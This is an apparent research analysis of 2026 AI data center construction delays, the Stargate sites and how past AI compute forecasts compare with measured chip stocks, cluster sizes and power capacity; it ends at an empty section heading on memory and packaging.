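The list should record the site, megawatts and date each company had promised as of a chosen day, and later announcements shouldn't change it. If a developer moves a site's date from December 2026 to December 2027 and the analyst updates the list, the site counts as on time again, though its computing power is a year late. For example, SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) reports that companies had pushed about 4.5 GW of US projects back to late 2027. SynMax mostly measures delay against the date in a company's earnings guidance, so when a company changes that date, its delay is measured from the new one.

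It is as important to check how much capacity was promised by a date as to check the date itself. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, announced a 1.2 GW campus in February 2025 and planned to have 50 MW of it running by the third quarter of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that treated the whole 1.2 GW as due in 2026. If Cloudburst misses its date, those estimates will overstate the late capacity by a factor of 24.

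Analysts also have to decide when a site counts as working. For a forecast of AI progress, that is when its chips are installed and an AI developer can use them. The data center developer Vantage expects to deliver the first building of a Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, in late 2026, but by "deliver" it means handing the finished building to the tenant. Epoch AI adds six months to a building's filed completion date to allow for installation and testing. By that estimate, even if Vantage delivers on time, the building might not be fully running until mid-2027.

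The share of projects that are late can be very different from the share of capacity that is late. The research firm Currence (formerly Sightline Climate) found that campuses with some or all of their power generated on site make up fewer than 10% of announced facilities but nearly half of announced capacity, according to *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026). A shortage of gas turbines could delay most of those campuses but barely change the share of projects that are late.

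Canceled projects have to stay on the list, with zero megawatts delivered. Otherwise a developer's record improves whenever it gives up on a late site. They also make an average delay impossible to calculate, since a canceled site never opens. A delivery rate avoids the problem:

delivery rate = megawatts working by the deadline ÷ megawatts promised for the deadline

Calculating it again six and twelve months later shows how much of the missing capacity was only late.

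### One pipeline with a high and a low delay figure

Suppose that in January 2026, ten invented sites are due to open by the end of the year, with 3,000 MW between them.

| Sites | Promised for 2026 | Under construction in January? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four campuses that cloud companies build for themselves | 1,200 MW | Yes | Open on time |
| Two leased sites | 350 MW | Yes | Open on time |
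| One leased site | 50 MW | Yes | Opens five months late |
| Two campuses by new developers | 1,000 MW | No | Open in 2029 |
| One campus by a new developer | 400 MW | No | Canceled |

In January, an analyst sees no construction for 1,400 MW of the 3,000 MW (47%). Four of the ten projects (40%) end up more than three months late or canceled. By the end of the year, 1,550 MW of the 3,000 MW (52%) has been delivered.

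In January, a more skeptical forecaster who didn't believe the three new developers predicted 1,600 MW. By December, that forecast had fallen by only 50 MW, or 3%. An analyst who drops the canceled site and accepts the new 2029 dates also finds that only 3% of the remaining capacity is late, or 50 MW of 1,600 MW.

These calculations are all correct. The 48% shortfall is the right figure for judging announcements. But if a forecast of AI compute never included the three speculative campuses, their failure is no reason to lower it, and the 3% figure is the relevant one.

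### Sightline, SynMax and SemiAnalysis

The dispute began in February 2026 with Sightline Climate's count of large data centers worldwide. Axios reports that up to 11 GW of the 16 GW due that year had only been announced and showed no signs of construction, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline Climate (2026) predicted that 30–50% of the 16 GW would not be finished that year. It cited 2025, when 26% of expected capacity was late, though Latitude Media reports the 26% as a share of 110 projects rather than of capacity.

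Sightline's prediction is hard to reconcile with its own count. If 30–50% of the 16 GW is late, 8–11 GW opens on time. Sightline counted only 5 GW under construction, so the other 3–6 GW would have to come from sites where no work was visible with about ten months left. Either the prediction was too optimistic or, more likely, the count missed a good deal of construction.

Even the 8 GW in Sightline's pessimistic case would be a record, about a third more than the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025. Much of the press coverage left this out. In April, Bloomberg published Sightline's figures for the United States, about 12 GW due and 5 GW under construction. Other outlets turned them into claims that half of the country's data centers faced delay or cancellation, although Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations.

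SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations in satellite images, then checks them against permits, company statements and interviews. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* says the Financial Times reported on April 16 that SynMax had found almost 40% of US data center projects at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes these as projects due in 2026 that were likely to miss their dates by more than three months.

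SemiAnalysis replied in June that its own forecast for the end of 2026 had barely changed in six months, by 1% for large cloud companies' own sites and by less than 5% for leased sites. It had forecast the speculative megaprojects on Sightline's list for 2028 or later from the start. It considers a project reasonably safe once the developer has secured at least two of land, a power source and permits.

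| Firm | What it counted | What it compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate | Announced capacity worldwide, sites over 50 MW | Developers' announced dates | 30–50% of capacity likely to miss 2026 |
| SynMax | US projects | Company guidance or an industry database | Almost 40% of projects likely over three months late |
| SemiAnalysis | North American capacity it considers credible | Its own forecast six months earlier | Down or up by about 1% (self-built) and under 5% (leased) |

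So the three results can all be nearly right, as in the invented pipeline, but they conflict on one point. SemiAnalysis says the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States, which would make Sightline's total of 5 GW far too low. That is plausible, but Sightline counted only capacity due in 2026, and SemiAnalysis doesn't specify how much of its figure was due that year.

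The SemiAnalysis figures are also weaker evidence of on-time construction than they appear. A forecast may hardly change because it is accurate or because the forecaster is slow to revise it, and sites that open early can offset late ones in the total. SemiAnalysis says it "successfully predicted" that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, but it wrote this in June, before the outcome was known, and its forecast had matched only CoreWeave's own guidance.

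SynMax's June post is closer to SemiAnalysis's view than the headlines suggest. SynMax found several projects ahead of public expectations for the next few quarters. It estimated that current delays would reduce public companies' earnings by a total of just over $3 billion by the end of 2027, assuming that a large cloud company earns $3.5 million per megawatt per quarter. At that rate, $3 billion equals about 860 MW arriving one quarter late, which is small compared with the more than 50 GW that public companies plan to add by 2030. The delayed capacity would be larger if many of the late sites belong to landlords, who earn much less per megawatt.

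All of these firms sell an alternative to companies' announced dates, so each gains when customers distrust those dates. Sightline used its finding to launch a newsletter. When it became Currence, it launched a paid service that scores each project's credibility, and its founders wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* (Zou and Taylor) that roughly half of announced US capacity will never be built. SynMax sells satellite tracking and invites investors to ask about specific companies. SemiAnalysis sells its forecast to technology companies and investors.

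MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) cites figures from GlobalData, another research firm, showing that 526 of 583 data center projects announced in 2025 had not reached construction by June 2026. GlobalData rated only 31 of those 526 as highly likely to do so. Most of them could not have been late yet, because they were at most 17 months old and a large data center typically takes two to three years to permit, power and build. The older projects are more worrying, since 387 announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 had not begun construction either.

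### What images, permits and filings can show

Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so even a small research group can check a campus regularly. At a resolution of 50 centimeters, an analyst can see rows of backup generators, the large round fans of cooling towers and the transformers in a substation. A similar building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

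Images can provide good evidence that a site is not ready, such as the missing chillers at Denton and Nebius. They are less useful for confirming that a site is ready, because the last months of work happen indoors, so analysts rely on indirect signs. When two buildings at OpenAI's Abilene campus looked complete in March 2026, Epoch AI noticed fewer parked cars beside them than beside the buildings already in use, and suspected that the two new buildings weren't fully running. SynMax also flies one or two drones a week with thermal cameras, which can detect heat from working equipment.

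Permits and building filings give dates and sizes that companies may not publicize. In Texas, developers file an expected completion date for each building, but nobody has to correct it when the work runs late. Abilene's fourth building was due by late March 2026, according to a filing, but Oracle's statements suggest that it still wasn't running a month later.

Only the companies can say directly that chips are working. Statements to investors are more reliable than press releases, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. Investor statements can still be vague about what "delivered" or "operational" covers. Companies also choose what to disclose. The developer QTS publishes the status of its projects, so Sightline could tell that about a quarter of a nearly 5 GW pipeline was still under construction after its promised date at the end of 2025. Amazon, Meta and Stargate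 don't share comparable timelines.

Abilene shows why it helps to combine all three. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI then moved its date for the other two to late May. It had earlier judged that the first two buildings were both probably running in September 2025, then moved its date for the second to December. Both errors made the site look further along than it was.

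### Stargate: one site running, six under way

OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX announced Stargate in January 2025, with a budget of $500 billion and a goal of 10 GW. By April 2026, it had seven US sites with a combined planned capacity of over 9 GW.

| Site | Planned total power | Evidence of progress in 2026 | Completion projected by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 10 | Last two buildings around November 2026 |
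| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Construction well under way in October | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Foundations in February, still under construction in September | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Steel frame and roofing for the first building in March | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Foundations in February | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Foundations in March | Late 2028 |
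| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Some cleared land in February | Unknown |

Abilene is the only site with a long enough record to check against its promised dates. In March 2025, its developer, Crusoe, expected to energize the first two buildings in the first half of that year and the other six by mid-2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists each building at 103 MW of IT power and estimates when each was fully operational. By those estimates, the first two were ready in late September and late December 2025, three to six months after the promised date. Some of that gap is the time between energizing a building and filling it with working chips, since Oracle began delivering racks in June.

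For the other six buildings, the delivery rate was 33% at the end of June 2026. It had reached 67% by September 10, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered 618 MW across the campus, and it probably reached 100% in November. Weighted by capacity, these buildings were about two months late on average.

Epoch AI inferred the November date, however, and Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI reasoned that Building 8 looked in March the way Building 3 had looked the previous September, and that Building 3 started running seven months after that. But Epoch AI's own records show Building 3 starting in late May, eight months later, which would put Building 8's start in late November. Oracle has confirmed 618 MW of Abilene's 824 MW, and the rest is likely but not certain.

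The other sites probably added little or nothing in 2026. Regulatory filings listed the first Milam County building as due by October, and Epoch AI usually adds six months to such dates, which gives April 2027. At Shackelford County, SynMax saw work on only one of six cleared plots in early April and thought even the first building was more likely to be ready in 2027. The late-2026 date there covered only one of ten buildings, so about 140 MW was at risk of delay, although Tom's Hardware reported the date as if it covered the whole 1.4 GW of IT power.

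Power could have delayed the later buildings there. The first gas permit covered 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026) reports that regulators approved a replacement permit on November 19 for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW. They had resumed such approvals only that week, after a two-month pause.

Several Stargate dates appear to have moved. One example is the disputed shift of some Oracle sites from 2027 to 2028, which MEED places in December 2025. OpenAI had said that Milam County and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Milam County to be complete until late 2028. At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, Oracle's public date is more than a year earlier than Epoch AI's date for the full campus.

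OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy, the SoftBank subsidiary building the Milam County site, all told the Financial Times in April that their projects were on schedule. A company can truthfully say that after changing the schedule, so these statements are weak evidence against delays unless we know the original dates.

The partners have also dropped some plans. They halted projects in the UK and Norway, and OpenAI decided not to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900 MW site, so OpenAI's decision may not have changed the world's total compute much.

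In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). If that campus is in addition to the seven earlier sites, the lease cut the share of Stargate's announced capacity that was running by about half, even though it delayed no construction. Comparing a company's running capacity with its total announced capacity is therefore a poor way to measure delays, especially when the company keeps announcing more.

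### No final count for 2026 yet

By early December, none of the three firms had published a full count of what opened in 2026. A July report from Currence repeated February's figures of 16 GW, 5 GW and 11 GW instead of updating them. Some of the predictions can't be scored until 2027. A site due on December 31 won't be more than three months late until April, so SynMax's 40% prediction can't be scored before then.

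Sightline's prediction will be the easiest to check. It will be correct if 8–11 GW of the 16 GW on its February list is operating at the end of the year. Sites not on the list shouldn't count, even if they push the world total above 11 GW. SemiAnalysis's forecast will be hard for outsiders to check, because the company published how much the forecast had changed but keeps the detailed version for paying clients.

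Buyers are short of data center space. The property firm CBRE found that only 1.4% of the 10.9 GW in its primary markets was vacant in the first half of 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly looking for sites of just 20–30 MW to use while they waited for gigawatt campuses (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*). About four such sites would match the capacity of one Abilene building. Both reports are consistent with late construction, but they are equally consistent with on-time construction and demand that has grown faster than anyone planned for.

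On the evidence so far, SemiAnalysis's estimate of the usable compute lost to delays in 2026 is probably the closest. Most of the capacity in the alarming headlines was never likely to open that year. SemiAnalysis's small revisions are much less reassuring about 2027 and 2028, when the 4.5 GW of deferred projects and most of Stargate are now due. SynMax found that half of the projects due in the last quarter of 2025 had cleared their land by June 2024, about 18 months ahead, but that many of those due in the last quarter of 2027 were behind that pace.

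For a site with a customer, a power source and construction well under way, a forecaster can add two to six months to the promised date, which fits Abilene, Denton and Nebius. Six months may be too much for an experienced builder, since some projects are running early. A forecaster shouldn't count a site that still lacks any two of land, power and permits towards compute in the next two years, whatever date its developer has announced.

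## Scoring past compute forecasts

In 2024 and 2025, several forecasters published figures for the world's AI compute, its largest data centers or its largest training runs. If construction delays have held AI back a lot, the actual figures for late 2026 should be well below those forecasts. Delays at Denton and Abilene don't show whether AI as a whole has less compute than people expected, because other sites may open early and a company whose building is late may be able to use its chips elsewhere.

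### How fast computing capacity has grown

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold was growing 2.5-fold a year, or doubling about every nine months, down from about sixfold a year in 2023. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia, for example, had started shipping its new Rubin chips but had not booked any sales of them by July. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

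Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total AI chip sales through about the end of 2025 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, so roughly 10 million of those were sold that year. If sales in 2026 are 2.5 times as large, the stock will reach about 40 million by the end of 2026.

The nine-month figure is not directly comparable with the older seven-month one, so the difference does not by itself show a slowdown. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge of 2023. The nine-month figure covers only new sales since 2024.

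All of these estimates count chips sold, including any that don't yet have a data center to run in. Li and Bye (2026) warn in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that data center construction could delay when new hardware comes online. Sales figures would reveal such a delay only after buyers cut their orders. The records for the largest single site are better for detecting delays, because Epoch AI counts capacity there only when a site appears to be operating.

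The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The computing power of the same chips grew 2.6-fold.

The two rates differ because an agent writes its output one token at a time, and for each token the chips read the model's parameters from memory. The chips often spend longer waiting for memory, or for data from other chips, than calculating. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, described in *AI chips*, therefore counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By that measure, a unit of peak computing power did about 1.8 times as much agent work in mid-2026 as a year earlier. The 2.6-fold figure is the better guide for pretraining, and the 4.6-fold figure is better for serving agents and for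 the attempts that models generate during reinforcement learning.

Such estimates depend heavily on the work the chips are doing. Epoch AI calculated that the world's chips at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second when running a model similar to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. Most of that 40-fold range comes from differences in the length of requests.

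### Epoch AI's 2024 study: 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The study assessed only technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

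Epoch AI estimated each possible limit separately.

| Possible limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
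| Minimum time to process each batch of data | Fixed by chip and network design | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint, followed by chips. To estimate the power needed for a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s and drew about 27 MW including cooling. The larger run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit training to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, those changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or roughly 6 GW.

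For supply, the study assumed that US data center capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW in 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, up from 3 GW at the end of 2023. If the largest company had a third of the 30 GW and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run would get about 8 GW.

The supply estimate was far too low. Growth from 3 GW to 30 GW by 2030 would put AI capacity at 9 or 10 GW at the end of 2026. The sites in Epoch AI's database already have 15.7 GW of IT power worldwide, and in September Epoch AI estimated that the database, then slightly smaller, covered 44% of the world's AI compute. About 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. These figures suggest more than 20 GW in the US, at least double the study's path. The calculation is rough because a site's share of compute differs from its share of power, but that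 difference is too small to explain the gap.

Individual data center sites are also growing faster than forecast. The largest passed 1 GW, the bottom of the forecast 1–5 GW range, about four years early. The study called it unlikely that any planned American power station could supply more than 3 GW to a data center beside it by 2030. Two Stargate campuses now have plans for about 2.5 GW of on-site generation each.

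Forecasts of training runs are harder to score, because companies rarely disclose how large the runs are. A forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, with fourfold growth a year, implies that the largest run at the end of 2026 will be between 8 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, depending on whether "by 2030" means the end of that year or the start. As of July 2026, the largest known run was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Known runs are therefore somewhat behind the forecast, though a company may well have trained a larger model without announcing it. Late construction probably doesn't explain the gap, since Colossus 2 alone could finish a run 20 times the size of Grok 4 in under four months.

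### Aschenbrenner's ladder of clusters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler forecast in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The essay *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* starts from the cluster of about 10,000 H100-equivalents that trained GPT-4 and projects that the largest training cluster will grow tenfold every two years. The last column of the table gives the closest measured or expected figure.

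| Year | Forecast size (H100-equivalents) | Forecast power | Forecast cost | Largest known site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ~2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Billions of dollars | Colossus 1: 100,000, about 140 MW |
| ~2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | Tens of billions | Colossus 2: 1.475 million, 1.25 GW of IT power |
| ~2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | Hundreds of billions | Meta's Hyperion: 3.7 million expected by January 2028 |
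| ~2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | Over $1 trillion | None known |

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of cluster size were right for both 2024 and 2026. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a rate of nearly elevenfold every two years. But the test is fairly easy, because the forecast sizes are a factor of ten apart and the dates are approximate. A site half as large as Colossus 2 would also have seemed to confirm the forecast. Aschenbrenner also had in mind a cluster for training one developer's models, whereas SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies.

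The 2028 figure looks much harder to reach at a single site. If the record keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach almost 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 and 10 million by the middle of that year. Hyperion, the largest site Epoch AI expects in January 2028, would have less than two-thirds of the amount this trend implies for that month. A developer could still reach 10 million by linking several sites.

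Aschenbrenner's forecast overstates the power that its larger clusters need because it assumes one kilowatt per H100-equivalent throughout, with no gains in chip efficiency. If efficiency improves by a third each year, 100 million H100-equivalents in late 2030 would need around 35 GW. That is still enormous, but well below the forecast's 100 GW, which is more than a fifth of average US power generation in 2023. Epoch AI later used newer data to estimate that a data center of the size expected for 2028 could train a model about ten times larger than Aschenbrenner thought.

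Aschenbrenner also expected total AI investment to pass $1 trillion a year by 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment in computing infrastructure in the United States reached 1.4% of GDP, or roughly $440 billion a year, in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom. The worldwide figure is higher, so $1 trillion in 2027 is plausible but not certain.

### AI 2027 and its grades

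*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over coding and then AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated how much hardware would exist by then, projecting that the world's AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.

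Dean derived that rate from the supply chain for chips. As AI 2027's *Research* summarizes it, production of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need would grow 1.6-fold a year, as would the capacity to package memory and processors together. Production of silicon wafers would grow 1.1-fold a year, and AI's share of them 1.5-fold. Each of these three inputs would allow about 1.6 times as many AI chips each year, and better chip designs account for the rest of the growth.

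At Dean's rate, the stock would be a little over 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, close to the 40 million estimated above. The match is partly luck, because two errors roughly cancel. Dean's starting figure was higher than Epoch AI's data imply for March 2025, and growth since then has been faster than Dean expected. For the stock to reach 100 million by December 2027, chip sales would have to grow about 2.4-fold in 2027, which is close to the current trend.

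*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) scores each quantity by its pace, where 100% means that it moved as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, put the overall pace at about 65%, then raised it to about 75% in a preliminary update in July.

Lifland and Kokotajlo found compute growth mostly on pace. Neither figure is a score for compute, and the overall score was low largely for other reasons. The best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than in the scenario, although its revenue slightly beat the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI research at the start of 2025, which made later progress look further behind.

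The largest training run may be the exception on compute. In the scenario, developers train models with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2027, or 20 to 40 times Grok 4's. Lifland and Kokotajlo were very unsure, but their best guess was that no leading company had done a run substantially larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

They were grading their own forecast, so they may have been somewhat lenient. But they published a spreadsheet of every prediction and its outcome, and their finding on compute agrees with the chip sales data.

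### Why Epoch AI expected growth to slow

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth was about to slow because larger projects take longer to build. Nobody knows how much a vastly larger AI system would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They would rather pay for a smaller increase, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to fund the next. But each increase takes longer to build than the last, so investors wait longer before each decision.

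The essay estimates lead times from the start of a project to the release of the model it makes possible.

| What the developer has to do | Value of its compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
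| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about one year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount had been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, Epoch AI expected it to get there around 2035.

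A five-year delay is possible even though $1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases from $15 billion, because each round of investment starts only after the previous one ends, so the delays add up. If the first 2.2-fold increase takes a year and each tenfold increase adds a year of lead time, then each 2.2-fold increase adds about four months. The second round would take 16 months, the third 20 months, and so on. OpenAI needs 5.3 rounds to get from $15 billion to $1 trillion. These rounds would take 5.3 years at a constant pace but about 9.3 years with growing lead times, so OpenAI would reach $1 trillion near the end of 2034.

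This is a growth slowdown, not a one-off lag. By the last round, OpenAI's compute would be growing only about 1.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI had several doubts about its argument. Investors might not have to wait for a model's release if they could predict its earnings from better benchmarks. Developers could shorten lead times by spending more or by seeking permits before they have funding, and xAI had built the first Colossus far faster than usual. Automation might eventually speed up construction too.

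The essay also allows that lead times might grow by four months for each tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", which doesn't match its headline figure of a year. On the arithmetic above, growth of eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in about 2033, and four months in about 2032.

There is no sign of the slowdown in spending so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If each round took four months longer than the last, OpenAI's growth should have fallen to about 1.8-fold a year by now.

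Investors don't seem to be waiting for each round to pay off, either. Anthropic already plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, many times what it has spent so far. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build, near the bottom of the essay's range. The essay cited Hyperion as a slow project due in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

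OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry for a while by renting a larger share of what cloud companies build. The cloud companies' capital spending has grown more slowly. It has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which works out to about 1.6-fold a year. Once the two developers use most of the available capacity, they can't keep growing three- or fourfold a year unless the cloud companies expand faster.

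The essay probably put the start of the slowdown too early, but it could still be right about higher levels of spending. The longest lead times it gives are for chip factories, which matter most once a single company needs hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute, and no company has reached that point.

### Results that will have to wait until 2028–2030

Records up to late 2026 show that late construction has not so far left the world with much less AI compute than forecasters expected. Total capacity is close to Dean's forecast, the largest sites match Aschenbrenner's, and American AI power is well above Epoch AI's 2024 path. All three forecasts extended similar trends, so their successes are not independent. Epoch AI also produced most of the measurements, including those used to score its own work.

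Sites opened late throughout this period, so the growth in single-site records already includes the usual delays. A forecaster who extends that trend and then allows six months for construction delays would count the same delays twice. An extra adjustment makes sense only if delays are getting worse, or if the forecast starts from chip sales or companies' announced dates.

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP remains untested. Over 180 days at 35% utilization, it would need about 18 million H100-equivalents, which is 12 times as many as Colossus 2 has but less than half of the world's estimated stock. Enough chips probably exist already, but they are spread across many owners. Nobody has shown that one developer can buy, power and connect that many chips and spare them for half a year.

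Epoch AI's prediction that power would become a constraint before chips is also unsettled, since Li and Bye treat memory as the current limit on chip production. Dean's forecast can be scored in December 2027, and Aschenbrenner's forecast of a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents can be scored in 2028. The lead-time argument will take longest to judge. It will have failed at the scale where it should be strongest if OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute is still growing threefold a year in 2029, when that growth depends on building new chip factories.

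## Finding what limits compute growth

A late data center reduces the world's AI compute only if a shortage of powered buildings is what limits compute growth. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI expected power to run short before chips, but other analysts now say the limit is memory chips or money.

Suppose that next year chipmakers can supply chips for 22 GW of data centers, developers can finish 20 GW of powered halls, and investors will pay for 25 GW. Companies get 20 GW of working compute, and each gigawatt of halls that opens late reduces that total by a gigawatt. If developers can finish 23 GW of halls instead, chip supply limits the total to 22 GW, and the first gigawatt of halls to open late doesn't reduce it.

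### How to recognize each shortage

| Scarce input | Chips | Powered halls | Prices and orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power or buildings | Owners store chips they can't run | Almost none vacant | Powered space commands a premium |
| Chips | Buyers wait for deliveries | Some stand empty | Chip prices rise |
| Money | Available at short notice | Available at short notice | Orders fall and lenders charge more |

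The hourly rent for a chip is the easiest of these prices to find, but we can't use it to tell a power shortage from a chip shortage. The rent covers both the chip and the powered data center space it occupies, so it rises when either is scarce.

GPU rents have risen a lot in 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn on September 7, up 22% in a month and well above the $2.40 that Newkirk and colleagues used to value early power. An index for the newer B200 chip reached $6.01 in October, up 40% from its January low, according to *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* (龙). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November, but this is an "implied" price and may not be comparable with the October index.

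These rents are far above the cost of owning a chip. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center with 1 GW of IT power costs $8.5 billion a year, including the purchase of its servers spread over their working life. Such a site could hold about 500,000 GB200 chips, which are similar to the B200, at 2 kW each. Each chip would then cost about $1.94 per hour, less than a third of the October rent. Short-term rents also have to cover idle hours and profit, but a gap this wide suggests that working compute is scarce and that customers can pay for it.

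### Amazon's chips in storage

Amazon provides the best recent evidence of a power shortage. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal emails that Business Insider saw. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion worth each month after that. Some of its US sites didn't have enough power to run them, so it was storing racks in warehouses.

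At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion in servers and networking per gigawatt, $3 billion buys enough equipment for about 115 MW. The reported figures cover how much equipment Amazon was receiving, but not how much was in storage or for how long. If three months of deliveries were in storage, they would need about 350 MW. That is 2.5% of the 13.9 GW of data centers that Amazon already operates, according to the research firm Cleanview.

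An Amazon spokesperson called storing racks near their destination "best business practice". Some storage is normal, because power, cooling, buildings and hardware are rarely ready on the same day. A stockpile that grew for several quarters, or a cut in Amazon's orders from Nvidia, would be much stronger evidence than storage alone that power is limiting the company's compute growth.

The stored racks are also evidence of a chip shortage. Amazon used to take ownership of racks only when they reached the data center, but it now pays for some of them earlier. One explanation 龙 reports is that competition for Nvidia's chips is so fierce that Amazon has to secure them before it has anywhere to install them.

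Amazon also risks losing power it has already secured. Its internal "Secured Power at Risk" dashboard tracks transmission bottlenecks and contracts under which Amazon could lose grid capacity if a project misses a milestone. A late building could lead to a power shortage that lasts much longer than the construction delay.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the binding constraint on American computing and says that large cloud companies can't get enough of it to run the chips they already own. But it describes conditions in 2025 and doesn't say how many chips were idle.

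### Memory and packaging

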